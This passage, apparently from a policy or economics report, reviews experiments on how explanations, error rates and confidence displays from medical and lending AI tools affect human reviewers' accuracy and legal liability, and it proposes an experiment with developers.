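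This is some evidence against the idea that an explanation moves responsibility to the user, but not strong evidence, because nobody in the story checked the decision, so nobody could have used the explanation to prevent the harm. A better test would describe a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, and vary only whether the screen had shown a visibly bad reason for it. The result for the sexist explanation does give developers a reason to worry, since an explanation that exposes a bad system can hurt them more than giving no explanation.

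### Doctors who overrule the AI

In medicine, researchers have mostly asked whether doctors are legally safer following an AI system's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor who consulted an AI system on the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a cancer patient. The system recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

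In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
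|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In every sample, doctors who rejected standard advice were judged worse than those who accepted it, although the gap among Americans shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. When the advice was unusual, doctors in the newer samples were judged about the same whether they accepted or rejected it. These results weigh against some legal scholars' expectation that doctors would get into trouble for following unorthodox advice from a computer.

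If agreeing with the tool is never much riskier than disagreeing, being able to spot its errors is less useful in court. But a doctor who correctly overrules a bad recommendation prevents the harm, so the patient has no reason to sue. The experiments leave out the lawsuits that a legible tool would prevent, because every story in them begins with an injured patient.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical malpractice cases, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants learned either that the radiologist had worked without AI, that the AI had also missed the problem, or that the AI had found it. Some of those in the AI conditions also heard how often the AI makes mistakes.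 In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient varied widely.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its error rate | 34% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |
| AI found it, and its error rate | 49% |

In a study with mock jurors, participants judged a radiologist who overruled a correct AI alarm much more harshly than one who had no AI tool. Having a tool that made the same mistake helped the radiologist little, if at all, unless participants were told the tool's error rate. Unlike a real jury, they saw no witnesses and did not deliberate. They also judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show how much they would have blamed the developer.

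The same research group tested whether radiologists could protect themselves from liability by reading a scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The 282 participants considered a version of the brain-bleed case in which an AI tool had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan only after the flag, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The patient's injury was the same in both versions. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had missed the bleed.

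A hospital can therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk by changing the order in which they work, without buying a more legible tool. The extra reading takes up the hospital's time but requires no work from the developer. Like the defensive tests that Mansi and Riedl describe, it may replace some of the demand for legibility that liability would otherwise create.

### What error rates do for a radiologist in court

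Bernstein and colleagues' study used two kinds of error rate. If the AI had missed the bleed, participants heard its *false omission rate*, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. If it had found the bleed, they heard its *false discovery rate*, the share of its alarms that are false. The first can excuse a radiologist who trusted the tool, and the second can excuse one who overruled it. Bernstein thinks people who aren't told these rates assume that AI is always right. The rates had less effect in the chest case.

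This gives a liable radiologist a reason to want tools with published error rates. If a missed bleed leads to damages of $500,000, reducing the chance of losing from a half to a third saves an average of about $83,000 in each case that goes to a jury. Hospitals and their insurers could pay some of that saving to a developer that carefully measures its tool's error rates.

But the study tested only one error rate for all-clears and one for alarms, and a less favourable rate could hurt the radiologist's defence. If one all-clear in twenty were wrong, the patient's lawyer would ask why the radiologist had trusted any of them. If false alarms were very rare, dismissing an alarm would look reckless. Confidence figures for individual scans could be more damaging. A radiologist who dismissed a scan that the tool had marked as 90% likely to show a bleed would have to explain that decision to a jury.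 Reviewers who can be held liable might therefore prefer general error rates, which can help them in court, to signals for individual scans, even though those signals should help patients more.

### Radiologists with a probability on the screen

Signals for individual cases help patients only if reviewers use them well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's predictions, or both. The AI, an academic system from 2019, gave a probability for each condition, so the experiment was in effect a trial of a confidence display. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgement of five chest specialists.

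The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by about 4%.

That is discouraging for the idea that a display of uncertainty will prompt a careful second look. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence:

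log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from one's own reading)

An ideal reasoner sets both *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so *b* was below *d*. Underweighting alone would do no harm, because adjusting too little in the right direction is still an improvement. The harm arose because the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both drew on the same image.

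Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%. The AI, starting from even odds and relying on the same shadow, also arrives at 70%. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 70%. Treating the prediction as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 84%, and even giving it half weight would raise it to 78%.

An explanation showing which part of the image the AI relied on might expose the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test one, but they told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, and the radiologists still made the mistake.

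They also offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference to the results. A lawsuit is a much bigger threat than losing a small bonus, but if the problem is how people combine probabilities and not how hard they try, making them liable won't fix it.

The AI did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but only 13% of those who answered a survey at the end thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. If a hospital asked its staff whether to buy this tool, they would probably say it was useful.

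Reviewers' habits also change over time, which a short experiment can't capture. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none.

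The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the tool, or that they had stopped checking it properly. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two. Diagnostic speed and patient mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

### Explanations that persuade

The evidence on explanations is no better. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. Deliberately biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, from 73%. Some clinicians also saw saliency maps, which for the biased models often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The maps didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

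Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a reliable difference.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 257 medical students in which explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Competent participants who were suitably unsure of themselves lost the most when the AI was wrong, at 12.4 points. Overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall.

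The AI in that experiment was right 73% of the time. Over 1,000 cases, explanations would lead to about 46 more correct decisions where the AI was right and 13 fewer where it was wrong. A hospital that measured average accuracy would see about 33 fewer mistakes and buy the explanation feature. But explanations reduce mistakes by getting people to agree with an AI that is usually right, and they make people worse at noticing when it is wrong, which is the job an oversight mandate gives them.

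Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations selectively would be worth $2.59 billion a year to American healthcare, compared with $1.82 billion for requiring them everywhere. These estimates depend on many assumptions, but it makes sense that selective explanations would be worth more. A design duty that required an explanation for every output could be worse than one that let developers leave out misleading explanations.

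Written explanations may be especially persuasive. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on research in which narrative explanations discouraged people from overriding flawed recommendations. The researchers attribute this to people reading the text instead of checking for themselves.

Explanations do help in some circumstances. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's suggestions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them was much easier than solving the maze. When checking took about as much work as solving, people accepted the AI's answer. In De Chiara and colleagues' framework, the explanation has to reduce the effort of checking. A highlighted path through a maze does that, but a coloured patch on an X-ray mostly doesn't, because the radiologist still has to work out whether the patch shows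 disease.

### Who wants an explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), Alex Chan of Harvard Business School studied whether decision-makers want explanations. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI predicted default, and participants chose whether to look at the prediction and its explanation before deciding. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a flat bonus of 50 cents and others received a dollar that depended on repayment.

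The participants with money at stake were keener to see the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The explanation could reveal that the AI penalised women and borrowers who weren't white, and people who saw this were more likely to override its profitable advice. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. The avoidance faded when the explanation seemed purely financial or left out demographics.

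A radiologist has no comparable reason to avoid learning that a scan is hard to read. The result applies to buyers who profit from the errors, such as the insurer that saves money on wrongly denied claims. It may also apply to a hospital that could face a discrimination claim over a tool it knew to be biased. In these cases, Ramakrishnan's worry about developers who would rather not know extends to their customers, who won't pay for the information.

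In a secondary experiment, Chan measured what people would pay for an explanation before predicting whether a borrower would repay. Each participant named a maximum price and bought the explanation only if a randomly drawn price was lower, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They offered too little, even when the explanation complemented what they already knew and made their predictions more accurate. To value an explanation correctly, a person has to imagine what it might show and how each possibility would change the decision, and Chan finds that people do this badly.

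This experiment directly measures something the economic models had to assume, though with small stakes and online participants. In the earlier hospital group example, the developer will build the legible version only if a group that bears all the damages recognises at least two-thirds of what legibility saves it.

Buyers may therefore offer too little for explanations that work while approving of ones that only reassure them. A developer that responded to such buyers could spend more on explanations every year without making its tool's errors any easier to catch. A mandate that increased demand for explanations would then increase spending without increasing legibility, so spending alone would be a misleading measure of the mandate's effect on legibility.

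### An experiment with developers

Developers under an oversight mandate build tools knowing that someone else will check the output. The participants in these experiments were jurors, reviewers or buyers, and none of them was in that position. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment on factory inspection by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, in which people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Those who believed that a robot had already inspected the boards found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. But the first group was relying on an earlier check, whereas a developer would be relying on a later one.

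To test this directly, researchers could recruit about 260 machine-learning engineers and give each the same working scan-reading tool and a budget. The engineers could spend the money on accuracy, calibration or explanations, and keep the rest. Radiologists would then bid for the finished tools and use them on scans with known diagnoses, and missed errors would cost someone real money. The researchers would randomly assign each engineer to work under one of four sets of rules.

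| Does a radiologist check? | Who pays for missed errors? | Do bidders see independent test results? | What the economic models suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Developer | No | Spending on accuracy, almost none on legibility |
| Yes | Developer | No | More on legibility, less on accuracy |
| Yes | Radiologist | No | Little on legibility, except for features that look good |
| Yes | Radiologist | Yes | More on legibility, if bidders value the results correctly |

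Adding a radiologist while the developer still pays damages would show whether engineers change how much care they take just because they expect a check. Making the radiologist pay the damages instead would isolate the effect of liability. Publishing the test results would show whether price pass-through can offset that effect. With about 65 engineers under each set of rules, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

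The main outcome should be how well radiologists catch errors, not how much the engineers spend. One measure is the share of wrong outputs radiologists reject minus the share of correct outputs they reject. An explanation that persuaded them to accept everything would score zero, even if they liked the display.

Engineers in a short experiment have no lawyers, sales department or reputation to protect, all of which influence what real companies build. Hospitals that buy software jointly could run a more realistic version. They could invite developers to bid for contracts, decide at random which of them would have to share the cost of missed tumours and, a year later, test the tools they delivered.
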